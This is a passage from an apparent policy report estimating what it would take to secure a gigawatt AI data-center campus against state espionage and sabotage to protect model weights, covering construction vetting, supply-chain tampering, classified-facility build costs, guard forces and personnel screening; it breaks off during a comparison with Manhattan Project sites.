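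The overseas rules on **clearances** do not work at the scale of the reference campus. Sealing its 32 halls means finishing about 5 million square feet of wall, floor and ceiling. If a worker finishes 100 square feet a day, the job would take about 200 people one year. Electricians, pipefitters and cable installers then work inside the sealed halls, where they have as much opportunity to hide something as the finishing crew did. If they make up a quarter of a crew the size of Abilene's, another 1,600 people would need clearances. A private developer cannot grant government clearances, and it is already competing for electricians. For an eight-hall enclave, the same assumptions give about 450 people, which a private vetting program could plausibly handle.

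**Surveillance staff** would have to number about 1,900 to watch 6,400 workers as closely as the Soviets watched theirs in Washington. At the ratio the Americans used in Moscow, 160 to 240 would be enough, but that ratio failed. Abroad, these technicians need Top Secret clearances and training in both surveillance and the building trades, so a developer could not hire nearly 1,900 of them. Watching only the 400 people who fit out an eight-hall enclave would take about 120 at the Soviet ratio. Someone is also supposed to be present whenever workers fill a trench for the main utility lines. That would be hard on an 800-acre site where, according to Goldman, the crew had laid enough fiber-optic cable to circle the Earth 16 times.

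**Materials** present a different problem, because the overseas rules depend on suppliers not knowing which items will go into the SCIF. In high-threat countries, cleared Americans may pick at random up to 25 percent of the general building materials for use in the SCIF, and more only if someone can inspect each item. A spy who tampers with a few wallboards is therefore unlikely to get one into the SCIF. If materials are proportional to floor area, an eight-hall enclave needs an eighth of the campus's supply, which is well under the limit, but all 32 halls need half, which exceeds it. Materials that nobody can inspect have to travel under escort or in tamper-evident containers, and everything stays in a guarded store until the crew needs it. Storing wallboard this way is affordable, but transformers and chillers are too big for it and usually come from a factory that knows the destination.

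At Abilene's pace, with four halls per building, inspectors would need to accredit a hall about every two weeks. Cushman & Wakefield's *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026) puts the usual time to plan, build and accredit secure space at 12 to 24 months or longer. The halls could go through that process in parallel, and the overseas rules let an official grant interim approval after a successful inspection while paperwork is outstanding. But the National Counterintelligence and Security Center is revising the specifications, and facilities that are already accredited may have to meet the new requirements. A campus that takes years to build could easily have halls accredited under two versions of the specifications.

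### Splitting the work

The overseas rules also allow uncleared workers to install the main utilities under observation, while cleared workers close up the walls. A developer could use far fewer cleared workers by dividing the job in a similar way. An ordinary crew would build the shell, the substation and the cooling plant, and then a vetted crew would take over the interior and build the secure enclosure as a separate room.

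This leaves unvetted workers to build the foundations, steel frame, roof and underground pipes. Devices hidden there would be outside the shielding, so they would pick up only what leaks through. The enclosure should therefore have its own shielded floor on top of the concrete slab, and enough space around its walls for inspectors to walk. None of this protects the campus from sabotage, because the ordinary crew still has access to all the equipment that cools and powers the racks.

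The vetted crew is less likely to cause a breach but could cause a more serious one, because a single recruited member could put a device inside the shielding. Working in pairs helps, as does having a different pair inspect and photograph every wall before anyone covers it. With good photographs, inspectors can also check a suspicious spot years later without tearing down the whole wall. Inspectors would still miss a device built into a panel at the factory.

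A sweep for hidden devices should come after the walls are finished and before the racks arrive. One common method detects the semiconductors in a bug's circuits, which is why the builders in Moscow scattered diodes to confuse it. The 12,600 accelerators in a hall would interfere with it far more. Each hall has about 155,000 square feet of surface, so if each team covers 500 square feet an hour, four teams need about two weeks, which roughly matches the pace at which Abilene's halls opened. Sweeps are least reliable against devices buried deep in concrete, and they cannot find devices that arrive later inside a server.

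Finished halls also need to be strictly separated from ongoing construction. The specifications already require barriers when workers renovate an existing SCIF. On a campus, separation means that the live buildings have their own fence, gate, parking lot and guard force, and share no keys, tool stores or data networks with the construction site. An electrician should not be able to work in an unfinished hall and a live one on the same day.

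Even if the live halls are separated from the construction site, eavesdroppers can still get close to them. While thousands of builders are working on the controlled land around the halls, an attacker could hide a receiver in a pickup truck a few dozen yards from the racks. The first halls would therefore need enough shielding for that distance during construction, even if less would do once the campus is finished. Builders can also cut buried power and data lines, by accident or on purpose, and the live halls probably still share a substation with the rest of the site.

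The remaining option is to keep the most valuable weights off the site until the builders have left the surrounding area. Meanwhile, early halls could run older models or tenants' workloads. At Abilene, keeping the weights away would have meant waiting more than a year after the first building opened, a long delay for a company racing to train its next model. On a campus that grows for a decade, the enclave would have to go at one end, with a permanent buffer between it and the next phase. This option protects against eavesdropping during construction, but not against devices the builders left behind.

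### Equipment that arrives already compromised

Even an honest crew can install a machine that someone altered at the factory. Chillers, pumps, switchgear and backup batteries contain small computers that monitor and control them, and the campus will power these computers and often connect them to a network. IAPS lists tampering with cables, cooling and power systems before installation as a threat that defenders neglect. It considers Chinese-made components especially risky, but warns that products from elsewhere may be vulnerable too. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that China could spy on or sabotage data centers through many of the components it makes for them, and that moving production to the United States would take years.

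For building equipment, sabotage is a more serious danger than spying. A compromised power meter could show when a training run starts and stops, and a very precise one might reveal something about the calculations, but it has no direct access to the weights. A compromised pump controller could cut off the racks' coolant. If all eight buildings use the same type of controller, one hidden command could shut down the whole campus.

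The overseas SCIF rules forbid buying materials from countries that the State Department rates as critical technical threats. On an AI campus, a similar ban would have to cover the parts inside each machine, because an American chiller may have a foreign circuit board. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* notes that US agencies have begun banning some foreign-made equipment used in data centers. A ban on new purchases does not remove equipment that is already installed, and it may delay a developer's transformers. An owner whose campuses use the same model of transformer or chiller could randomly assign each unit to a campus after it leaves the factory. That would make it harder to target one site, but it would not help if the manufacturer had altered every unit.

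Government builders already treat a facility's control systems as part of its security design. The US Army Corps of Engineers bulletin *Cybersecurity Requirements for Design and Construction of Control Systems* (2026) covers the controls for heating, cooling, lighting and fire protection. A private developer could adopt similar requirements: no radios, no remote access for the manufacturer, and no outside connection to the control network.

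It could also keep most of the electronics out of the secure enclosure by letting only plain pipes and filtered power lines cross the wall. The pumps and their controllers would be in a separate plant room, where ordinary technicians could service them without entering the hall. This would do little to prevent sabotage, so the plant would also need simple temperature switches and hand-operated valves that still work if the controllers fail or someone uses them to attack the site.

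## What does it cost to build computing halls to classified standards?

Building the reference campus's 32 data halls to classified standards would add about $3 billion to its $31 billion price. Building all 4 million square feet to those standards would add about $5 billion. Both figures are rough because the best price data come from offices. The true cost could be anywhere from less than a third of these estimates to nearly twice as much.

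### What operators spend now

An old rule of thumb puts physical security at 1 to 1.5 percent of the cost of building a data center. Dunton (2025), in *Securing Data Centers*, a white paper for the Security Industry Association, calls the rule outdated but says that many budgets are still 5 percent or less. Some of the largest companies spend under 1 percent when they build at scale. Guidepost Solutions' *The Next AI Arms Race Is About Fortifying DataCenters* quotes John Bekisz as saying advanced security costs "as much as five percent of construction costs". Both sources come from the security industry, which would gain from larger budgets.

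Dunton's rule of thumb applies to the cost of land, the building shell, power, cooling, fire suppression and fit-out, but not chips. Those items cost about $10 billion on the reference campus, so the old rule gives $100 million to $150 million and the 5 percent figure gives $500 million. These amounts are about 0.3 to 0.5 percent and 1.6 percent of the whole campus's $31 billion cost. Applying 5 percent to that total would give a figure about three times too high.

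Some of this money buys little protection. Dunton describes cameras mounted 18 feet up that operators expected to recognize faces, and perimeter systems that did not work until after the data center opened.

### What a secure room costs

Consultants and trade magazines quote similar prices for SCIFs. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) gives about $500 per square foot for larger ones and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000, and Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* says the price often exceeds $500. None of the three separates the cost of security from the cost of an ordinary room.

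The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) does separate the two. It is a worksheet for early budgets that gives the extra cost of a SCIF as a multiple of the cost of an ordinary office building. For a SCIF of 50,000 square feet or more inside the United States, the multipliers are:

| | Without shielding | With shielding |
|---|---|---|
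| Size | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Soundproofing or radio shielding | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Limited supply of labor | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total extra construction | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Security staff during construction | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.9 to 1.3 |

The last row is the cost of having people watch the builders, which depends on the threat level. In the Corps's example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside an army headquarters, the ordinary cost was $252 per square foot. Security added $202 per square foot for construction and, even at the lowest threat level, $227 for supervision.

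The guidance expired in 2014, so its multipliers may be out of date, but the office price is easy to update. An example in the Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) uses $503 per square foot and adds about 12 percent for price rises up to 2027. The department's method subtracts 8 percent for a very large building. The two adjustments nearly cancel, so $500 is a reasonable base.

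At that price, a large shielded SCIF costs $1,150 to $1,350 per square foot more than an office. This premium alone is well above the market quotes, even though those may cover the full cost of the room. Commercial SCIFs may need less shielding and supervision than the Corps allowed for, or the quotes may exclude the building shell.

### What classified data centers have cost

The National Security Agency's data center in Utah is the best-documented large example. Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010) reports a plan for 1.5 million square feet and 65 megawatts. Only 100,000 square feet were for servers and storage. Technical support and offices had 900,000, and facilities such as a substation and fuel storage had 500,000. The NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011) gives one million square feet, probably because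 it leaves out the support facilities. The $1.2 billion contract did not cover computers or secure communications, which the intelligence historian Matthew Aid expected to cost nearly $2 billion more.

The agency planned another large computing center at its headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland. TechSpot's *NSA wants to build $896.5 million supercomputing center* gives its power as 60 megawatts. Two other sources probably describe the same project. Timmons Group, an engineering firm, lists about 70,000 square feet of equipment space, and Kiewit's *High Performance Computer Center (HPCC) 2* describes a complex of about 570,000 square feet with TEMPEST measures and protection against electromagnetic pulses.

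| | Utah | Fort Meade | Reference campus, ordinary construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction cost | $1.2 billion | $0.9 billion | $10 billion |
| Power | 65 MW | 60 MW | 1,000 MW |
| Cost per megawatt | $18.5 million | $14.9 million | $10 million |
| Equipment floor (sq ft) | 100,000 | 70,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per square foot of equipment floor | $12,000 | $12,800 | $5,000 |

The NSA figures are in roughly 2010 prices. The military's benchmark cost for an office has about doubled since 2012, so the Utah facility might cost $37 million per megawatt today, nearly four times as much as the reference campus.

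Security explains only part of that gap. The Utah plan had nine square feet of offices and technical space for every square foot of equipment floor, and a 65-megawatt site spreads its fixed costs over less capacity than a gigawatt campus does. The early plans cost even more per megawatt. *NSA Plans $1.6 Billion Utah Data Center* (Miller, 2009) reports that the agency first intended to build two 35-megawatt phases at $800 million each.

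Large intelligence buildings of other kinds often cost nearly $1 billion. The NSA's *FY 2022 Military Construction Program* (2021) requested $802 million for one building at Fort Meade and $299 million for an operations and records center. The NSA's *FY 2024 Military Construction Program* (2023) requested $885 million for the next building. These totals include ordinary construction, so they are weak evidence of how much security adds to the cost.

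### Amazon's classified gigawatt

Amazon is planning government computing on the scale of the reference campus. In November 2025, it announced that it would invest up to $50 billion to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts across its Top Secret, Secret and GovCloud regions, with work to start in 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Amazon announces $50B investment to expand AI and supercomputing capabilities*, 2025). GovCloud handles unclassified government work, and Amazon did not say how it would divide the power among the three. Amazon opened its first Top Secret region, which has no connection to the outside, in 2014.

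Amazon's plan works out at $38.5 billion per gigawatt, about the same as the $38 billion that Epoch AI uses for ordinary AI data centers. But the comparison is too rough to rule out a security premium of $3 billion or $4 billion per gigawatt, because the plan's "up to $50 billion" is a round number, part of the capacity is unclassified, and Amazon can save money by using its own chips.

Progress since then has consisted mostly of announcements. At its Washington summit in mid-2026, Amazon mentioned the $50 billion expansion again but gave no construction milestones. According to *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026), Amazon and Nvidia announced government sites with 100,000 GPUs on August 26. That is a quarter of the reference campus's accelerators. The sites will handle work at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's cloud category for information classified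 up to Secret, and above. Amazon gave no opening date and did not say whether the sites would be one campus or several.

### An estimate for the reference campus

The estimate is what secure rooms, shielded enclosures for the racks, and a hardened perimeter would add to a developer's cost for an ordinary campus with ordinary security.

1. In the low case, rooms cost $350 more per square foot. This is the Corps's multiplier for an unshielded SCIF, 0.7, times $500. It assumes that the controlled land around the buildings makes room shielding unnecessary and that nobody watches the builders, as the domestic SCIF rules allow.
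2. The middle case adds room shielding and the lightest level of supervision. The multipliers are 1.4 and 0.9, which makes $1,150.
3. The high case uses the heaviest supervision, 1.3, and adds 30 percent to the total. The Department of Defense allows that much for a unique design with "extremely complex or innovative technology". The result is about $1,750.
4. All 5,600 racks get shielded enclosures at $25,000, $100,000 or $300,000 each. These prices are guesses. The highest is about a tenth of the $3.1 million price of a rack.
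5. A square site of 800 acres, the size of Abilene's, has a perimeter of about 4.5 miles. The assumed cost is $5 million, $20 million or $50 million per mile. The highest figure is meant to cover the kind of boundary that surrounds US nuclear-weapons plants, with two fences, sensors and cameras between them, and vehicle barriers.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms, data halls only | $0.7 billion | $2.3 billion | $3.5 billion |
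| Rooms, all 4 million square feet | $1.4 billion | $4.6 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Rack enclosures | $0.14 billion | $0.56 billion | $1.7 billion |
| Perimeter | $0.02 billion | $0.09 billion | $0.2 billion |
| **Total, data halls only** | **$0.9 billion** | **$2.9 billion** | **$5.4 billion** |
| Share of the $10 billion for everything but computers | 9% | 29% | 54% |
| Share of the $31 billion total | 3% | 10% | 17% |
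| **Total, all 4 million square feet** | **$1.6 billion** | **$5.2 billion** | **$8.9 billion** |
| Share of the $10 billion for everything but computers | 16% | 52% | 89% |
| Share of the $31 billion total | 5% | 17% | 29% |

Even in the low case, building the halls to classified standards would cost nearly twice what the 5 percent figure would provide, and ordinary security would be an additional cost. In the middle case, an eight-hall enclave would cost about $0.8 billion, or less than 3 percent of the campus's price.

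The table leaves out some smaller items. The Department of Defense's example adds about 12 percent to a project for contingencies, supervision and overhead. The benchmark prices in the department's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) also exclude the installation of intrusion alarms, wiring for electronic security, and any antiterrorism measures beyond the minimum. An operator's ordinary security budget would cover some of these.

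### How well do office prices fit a data hall?

The difference in size between an office and a data hall matters less than one might expect. The cost per square foot of a secure room depends heavily on the combined area of its walls, floor and ceiling divided by its floor area. That ratio is about 2.5 for both a 7,500-square-foot office with a 10-foot ceiling and a 62,500-square-foot data hall with 30-foot walls, because the hall's extra height offsets its extra width.

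Pipes and cables are a bigger problem. Each hall needs about 26 megawatts for its computers, which is about 31,000 amps at 480 volts, and every conductor that crosses the shield needs a filter. Bringing in power at 13,800 volts would cut the current to about 1,100 amps, but the transformers would then have to be inside the secure room, and the people who maintain them would have to work there.

Cooling requires about 600 liters of water per second per hall if the water warms by 10°C. That flow needs a pipe about 20 inches across. An empty metal pipe that wide lets through radio waves above about 350 megahertz, and filling it with water lowers that threshold. Builders can block the waves by dividing the opening into many narrow metal tubes, but these also slow the flow. Liquid cooling still makes the halls much easier to shield than air cooling would, because removing the same heat with air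 would take more than 2,000 times the volume.

The 30 percent allowance in the high case comes to about $25 million per hall. That seems reasonable for filters and special pipework, but an engineer would need to design one hall to confirm the figure.

The Corps's allowance for supervision may be much too high for a site this large. In the middle case it comes to $900 million for the halls alone, which would pay for 4,500 person-years of work at an assumed $200,000 per person per year. The worksheet's lowest threat category has an "observation level" of 9 percent. If that means nine watchers for every 100 builders, a crew the size of Abilene's would need about 580 watchers. Two years of their work would cost $230 million, which would lower the middle case for the halls from $2.9 billion to $2.3 billion.

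The estimate looks too low compared with the NSA's data centers and too high compared with market prices for SCIFs. At Utah's cost per megawatt, even without adjusting for inflation, everything but the computers would cost $18.5 billion, which is close to the high case for the whole campus. But if Plante Moran's $500 per square foot is the full extra cost of a large secure room, the halls-only total would be about $1.7 billion. The market figure is probably closer for construction alone, since Utah's price includes so much office space. It is less useful for estimating the cost of state-level protection, because few commercial SCIFs need shielding around every rack as well as every room.

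The extra cost per square foot affects the total most. Going from the low case to the high case adds $2.8 billion for the halls and $5.6 billion for the whole campus. Of the $1,400 difference per square foot, $650 is for watching the builders, about $400 is for the complexity allowance and $350 is for shielding the rooms. The next largest factor is whether the standard applies to only the halls or the whole campus, a difference of $2.3 billion in the middle case. The price of rack enclosures can change the total by $1.5 billion, and the perimeter by only $0.2 billion. A developer who wants a better estimate should therefore start by asking the accrediting official how much monitoring the construction requires and whether the rooms need shielding.

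### Adding protection later

A company might prefer to build ordinary halls now and secure them only if its models become dangerous enough. Armag's *How to “SCIF” a Modular Data Center* describes how to convert a factory-built data center. Workers remove the walls and ceilings, install shielding on all six sides, and filter or block every opening. The site has to shut down, sensitive equipment may have to move out, and accreditation is still not guaranteed because nobody controlled the original construction. Armag says a new secure unit can cost no more than a conversion. It sells such units, but the problems it lists are real for any hall with racks on an unshielded floor.

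Government conversions can be expensive even for offices. A budget list from the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, includes $35.5 million for SCIF modifications at one complex at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama. That is about half of what the rooms would add to the cost of a single data hall in the middle case.

The extra cost of working in an existing building can be estimated from a Department of Defense example in which contractors replace most of an office's interior, wiring and pipes. The new work costs $286 per square foot and removing the old materials costs another $58. Working around limits on noise, dust and storage adds 15 percent to both. The total is $396 per square foot, 38 percent more than the new work alone. At that rate, securing the reference campus's halls after they open would raise the middle cost of the rooms from $2.3 billion to $3.2 billion.

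In a retrofit, idle computers would cost more than the construction. One hall accounts for about $219 million of the campus's yearly cost of ownership, so closing it for six months would lose about $110 million worth of computing, or $3.5 billion across all 32 halls. Including the rack enclosures and the perimeter, the retrofit would cost about $7.3 billion, two and a half times as much as designing the protection in from the start.

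Dunton says developers who cut security features late in a project tend to retrofit them afterward. A developer who isn't sure what a hall will need could at least install the shielded floor before the racks arrive, since it is the hardest part to add later. The Corps's multipliers imply a cost of about $160 per square foot of shielded surface, or about $320 million for the floors of all 32 halls. If having the floors in place shortened the closure for a later upgrade from six months to three, it would avoid $1.75 billion in lost computing. With that saving, the floors would be worth the money if the chance of needing the upgrade were above about 18 percent.

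A company that can wait could also convert each hall when it replaces the accelerators. The racks have to come out then anyway, so the company would avoid most of the cost of idle computers.

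## What does it cost to guard and staff a protected campus?

Protecting the reference campus's data halls would cost about $530 million a year in the middle case, roughly as much as the site's electricity. Guards and other staff account for a little over a quarter of the total, and the rest pays for the secure rooms, the perimeter and the shielded rack enclosures. The plausible range is $180 million to $1.1 billion a year.

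### How many guards does a campus need?

Planners start from a stated threat, which specifies the number of attackers, their weapons, and how much help they have from insiders. They then add up how long the barriers would delay those attackers after the first alarm. Enough guards must be able to arrive within that time to defeat the attackers.

Suppose raiders trip an alarm at the campus fence. They might need one minute to drive to a building, one to cut through its metal panels, three to break into a hall, and five to pull out drives or smash racks. Guards would then have five minutes to arrive before the raiders enter the hall and ten before they finish. A team based at the center of a square 800-acre site is at most 0.8 miles from any point on it, so at 20 miles per hour it arrives in under two and a half minutes. These times are illustrative, but they suggest that one central team can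 meet the SL5 draft's five-minute limit.

Thieves also have to leave with what they stole, so guards who arrive late can still stop them at the gate. Saboteurs can succeed without escaping, and some can do damage without entering the site. In 2013, gunmen disabled 17 transformers at a substation near San Jose, California, by shooting from outside the fence. The campus's outdoor chillers and substation are exposed to the same kind of attack.

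Stopping covert entry requires a different force. A few guards at each door are enough if the sensors and searches work. Adding more does little, because the most likely intruder is an employee with a valid badge. The American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders.

Commercial nuclear plants are the closest private comparison for defending a campus against an armed raid. Federal rules require each plant to keep at least ten armed responders on site at all times, and regulators test them with mock attacks. A state that wants to steal model weights has good reasons to avoid a gunfight, which would reveal the theft at once and might start a war. Ten responders therefore seem a reasonable minimum for an AI campus too.

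On that basis, the reference campus needs 36 posts staffed around the clock: ten responders, four guards at two vehicle gates, four on patrol, two in alarm stations, and two at the entrance to each of the eight buildings. RAND's SL5 measures include multiple armed guards at protected areas. If each of the 32 halls counts as a separate area, the number of entrance guards rises from 16 to 64 and the total number of posts to 84.

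### Drones and bombs

On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Persian Gulf. The American Security Project describes this as the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. Amazon said drones had "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and one had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, according to Fortune (2026). The strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and water from fire suppression caused more damage. Amazon expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg Government's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

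Private guards cannot stop a military air attack. Only armed forces with radar, interceptors and the authority to fire can do that. In Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026), the former federal prosecutor Brian Levine says a data center can do little about a bomb from an F-16. Private guards in the United States generally have no legal right to jam or shoot down even a small drone. Government sites have more options, and the agency that runs the US nuclear weapons plants is buying new counter-drone systems for those plants.

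Federal rules excuse owners of commercial nuclear plants from protecting them against attacks by "an enemy of the United States", which leaves that job to the government. No equivalent rule exists for AI campuses. According to the American Security Project, no federal agency is in charge of responding to attacks on data centers, and no legal framework defines what the US government owes to privately owned sites abroad. The estimate below does not include air defense.

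### What does a guard cost?

A post staffed around the clock needs about five guards, because a year has 8,760 hours and one guard spends perhaps 1,750 of them on post after leave, sickness and training. The 36 posts therefore need 180 guards, and the 84 posts need 420.

The best public benchmark for guard costs is the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the nuclear weapons plants and laboratories. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $689.1 million for the NNSA's protective force of more than 2,200 officers, or about $313,000 per officer, including pay, training, weapons, vehicles and facilities. At this rate, one post costs about $1.6 million a year.

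Guards account for about half of NNSA's $1.3 billion security budget. For every dollar the agency spends on guards, it spends another 80 cents on sensors and barriers, vetting, protecting information, and planning, not counting what it spends to track nuclear material. An AI campus would need most of these things too.

The request gives no headcounts by site, but the Department of Energy's *DOE Laboratory Tables* give each site's security budget. The last column below is based on the assumption that every NNSA site has as many guards per dollar as the agency overall.

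| Site | Main work | Security budget, 2027 request | Guards (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, Tennessee | Enriched uranium | $228 million | 380 |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembling and dismantling warheads | $180 million | 300 |
| Nevada National Security Site | Weapons experiments | $148 million | 250 |
| Lawrence Livermore, California | Weapons design and supercomputing | $103 million | 170 |
| Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Tennessee | Mostly open science | $32 million | Not an NNSA site |

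Livermore, whose figure comes from the Department of Energy's *DOE Laboratory Table* (2026), is the most useful comparison. It moved its bomb-grade material elsewhere in 2012, so its guards mainly protect secrets, including those on a very large classified supercomputer. Its main site covers about one square mile, a little less than the reference campus. Its estimated 170 guards are close to the 180 that the 36 posts require. A force of 420 would be larger than the one at Y-12, where a thief could steal material for a bomb.

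A private company might pay less than NNSA. The low case below assumes $150,000 per armed guard, including training and equipment. But experienced people are hard to keep, even for the government. NNSA's convoy service, which moves nuclear weapons by road, gave its agents a 10 percent salary supplement in 2026 on top of a 3.8 percent raise, because it was struggling to replace those who left. NNSA's spending on protective forces rose 22 percent from fiscal 2025 to fiscal 2026.

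Government audits point to two further costs. In 2010, GAO's *Nuclear Security* urged the Department of Energy (DOE) to do more about guards' career length and retirement options, which are a problem for any employer that needs people fit enough to fight. An earlier audit by the DOE Office of Inspector General found that the department could save on mandatory overtime by processing new officers' clearances faster.

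### Who needs vetting?

The estimates below use the four designs compared earlier and the middle repair rate. They assume a security office of 10 to 50 people and, for the whole-campus design, 500 others who run the plant, offices and warehouses. With hardened halls or a partial enclave, two escorts are on duty in each protected building for ten hours a day, which requires employing about four people per building. The small inference building is assumed to admit very few visitors and has one escort and its own gate and response team.

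| | Whole campus | Hardened halls | Partial enclave | Inference facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 180 | 180 | 120 | 80 |
| Technicians | 100 | 100 | 25 | 10 |
| Device and parts inspectors | 153 | 153 | 38 | 2 |
| Escorts | None | 33 | 8 | 1 |
| Security office | 50 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| Everyone else | 500 | Escorted | Escorted | Escorted |
| **Total to vet** | **about 980** | **about 520** | **about 220** | **about 100** |

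Researchers could easily outnumber all of these people. Their offices are also Red Zones if they contain workstations on the protected network, so a laboratory with 1,000 such researchers would have to vet about three times as many people as it would for the hardened halls alone.

Thiergart and colleagues want every employee to fill out a private version of the SF-86, the long questionnaire for US security clearance applicants. The company would check the answers against sources that a private firm may lawfully use. For the top two of the five tiers, it would also interview the applicant and references. Staff in the third tier would have to report foreign contacts, those in the fourth would also have to give notice of travel, and those in the fifth would also have to accept limits on what they do after leaving the company. The company would rescreen the lowest tier every 18 months and the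 highest every 13, and monitor staff between screenings.

Government vetting costs much less than guards. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which investigates most applicants for clearances, charges other agencies $455 for a Secret clearance investigation and $5,890 for a Top Secret one (DCSA, 2025). Automated checks after that cost less than $100 a year. Investigating all 520 people for the hardened halls would cost $3.1 million, at about $6,000 each.

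Waiting for clearances is more expensive. In early 2025, the fastest 90 percent of Top Secret cases took about eight months on average. The agency has since reduced its backlog, so newer cases may move faster. If the company paid 520 people an average of $200,000 a year while they waited eight months, it would spend $69 million before they could work unescorted. It could avoid much of this by hiring early and giving people jobs outside the halls until they are cleared.

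### What can a private employer find out?

Private vetting is weaker mainly because a company can't see government records. DCSA's price list includes searches of FBI investigation files for $24, a federal database on financial crime for $10, and Interpol for $6. A private employer can't order any of them. A company may therefore interview an applicant for hours and never learn that the FBI has a file on one of the applicant's close contacts.

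The law also limits how a company can screen its staff. Federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. Companies also can't reserve jobs for US citizens unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it, so a laboratory that follows the SL5 draft voluntarily can't copy the citizenship rule for clearances. The draft leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, which matters because the field employs so many of them.

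State laws further limit how a campus can screen and monitor its staff. *Open Questions*, a web version of the draft's unresolved issues, says monitoring employees may be difficult in California and Illinois. Illinois requires written consent before an employer collects fingerprints or face scans, which the entry vestibules might use. California restricts background reports and gives employees rights over their personal data. A campus in Texas avoids some of these limits, but its researchers may well work in San Francisco, under California law.

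Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and doubt that it is enough against the most capable states. They suggest involving the government through classified contracts, information sharing, or a new law. Classified contracts would help least, because few technicians working on a commercial model need classified information.

A law that lets companies submit names for a government check looks more practical. Commercial nuclear plants must already submit the fingerprints of people with unescorted access for an FBI criminal-history check. For AI campuses, a useful check would also have to cover intelligence records, and the government might return only a yes or no to protect its sources. The American Security Project notes that no federal rule currently requires even a basic background check for people with access to AI data centers.

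Better vetting would still leave a large risk. If one applicant in a thousand would work for a foreign service, as in the earlier example, a group of 520 has a 40 percent chance of including at least one. Vetting that caught half of them would reduce the chance to 23 percent. The two-person rule and the device inspections are meant to guard against those the vetting misses.

### The yearly bill

The estimate covers the hardened-halls design and counts only what protection adds to the cost of an ordinary campus.

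1. The low and middle cases use 180 guards, at $150,000 and $313,000 each. The high case uses 420 at the higher price. All three add NNSA's 80 cents per dollar for systems, vetting and management.
2. Other staff cost an assumed $200,000 each. An ordinary campus also repairs its racks, so only the second person in each pair of technicians counts: 50 people in the low and middle cases and 100 in the high case.
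3. The low case has half as many escorts as the middle case, and the high case staffs the escort posts around the clock, which takes 80 people.
4. The low case inspects racks monthly and the others weekly, as RAND suggests. All three also inspect spare parts.
5. The capital premium of $0.9 billion, $2.9 billion or $5.4 billion is spread over time at 8 percent interest. Rooms and the perimeter last 20 years. Rack enclosures last five, because the next generation of racks may not fit in them.

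| Millions of dollars a year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guards | 27 | 56 | 132 |
| Security systems, vetting and management | 22 | 45 | 105 |
| Second technicians | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Escorts | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Device and parts inspectors | 9 | 31 | 33 |
| **Staff and operations** | **71** | **149** | **306** |
| Rooms and perimeter | 74 | 243 | 380 |
| Rack enclosures | 35 | 140 | 421 |
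| **Total** | **180** | **530** | **1,110** |
| Share of the campus's $7 billion yearly cost | 3% | 8% | 16% |

A gigawatt of electricity used all year costs about $525 million, assuming $60 per megawatt-hour. In the middle case, protection costs about as much as power, and both cost much less than the accelerators.

The least certain figure is the price of the rack enclosures, which alone can change the total by almost $390 million. The earlier prices were guesses, so a manufacturer's quote would improve this estimate more than a better count of guards. The total also depends on the interest rate, and with no interest the middle total would fall to about $380 million.

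The table leaves out computing time lost to inspections and repairs, any delay in opening the campus, and secure offices for researchers elsewhere. It also leaves out the $215 million a year the campus might spend if it destroyed failed accelerators instead of returning them, which is more than the cost of all the staff in the middle case.

Under the same middle assumptions, the other designs compare as follows:

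| | Whole campus | Hardened halls | Partial enclave | Inference facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $760 million | $530 million | $180 million | $53 million |
| Protected racks | 5,600 | 5,600 | 1,400 | 70 |
| Yearly cost per protected rack | $136,000 | $95,000 | $130,000 | $760,000 |

The small inference building has the lowest total cost but by far the highest cost per rack, because it needs almost as large a response team as a full campus. Guards and their support systems account for about $45 million of its $53 million total. A company or agency could avoid most of that by putting the building inside a government site that already has a protective force. The partial enclave has the same problem to a lesser degree, with a quarter of the full campus's racks but two thirds of its guards.

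The American Security Project estimates that US data centers need an additional $2 billion for cyber and physical defenses by 2030. That is less than the middle-case capital premium for SL5 at this one gigawatt campus, though the two figures describe very different levels of protection.

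## What do the Manhattan Project sites show?

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the example people usually cite as proof that a country can build enormous secret plants quickly. It comes up often in debates about AI. Harris and Harris note that a US congressional commission has recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" (artificial general intelligence). They argued in 2025 that the United States might need to start building a fully secure gigawatt data center within months.

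During the war, the Army put fences, passes and guards around the Manhattan Project's huge plants, and the builders still finished them quickly. But Soviet spies got the design of the bomb out of Los Alamos, which had far more guards per worker than Oak Ridge.

### Three sites in under three years

| | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Hanford, Washington | Los Alamos, New Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Enriching uranium | Making plutonium | Designing the bombs |
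| Builders arrived | October 1942 | March 1943 | Late 1942 |
| Land | 93 square miles | About 670 square miles | About 80 square miles |
| People at the peak | 82,000 employees | Nearly 50,000 in the construction camp | A few thousand employees |
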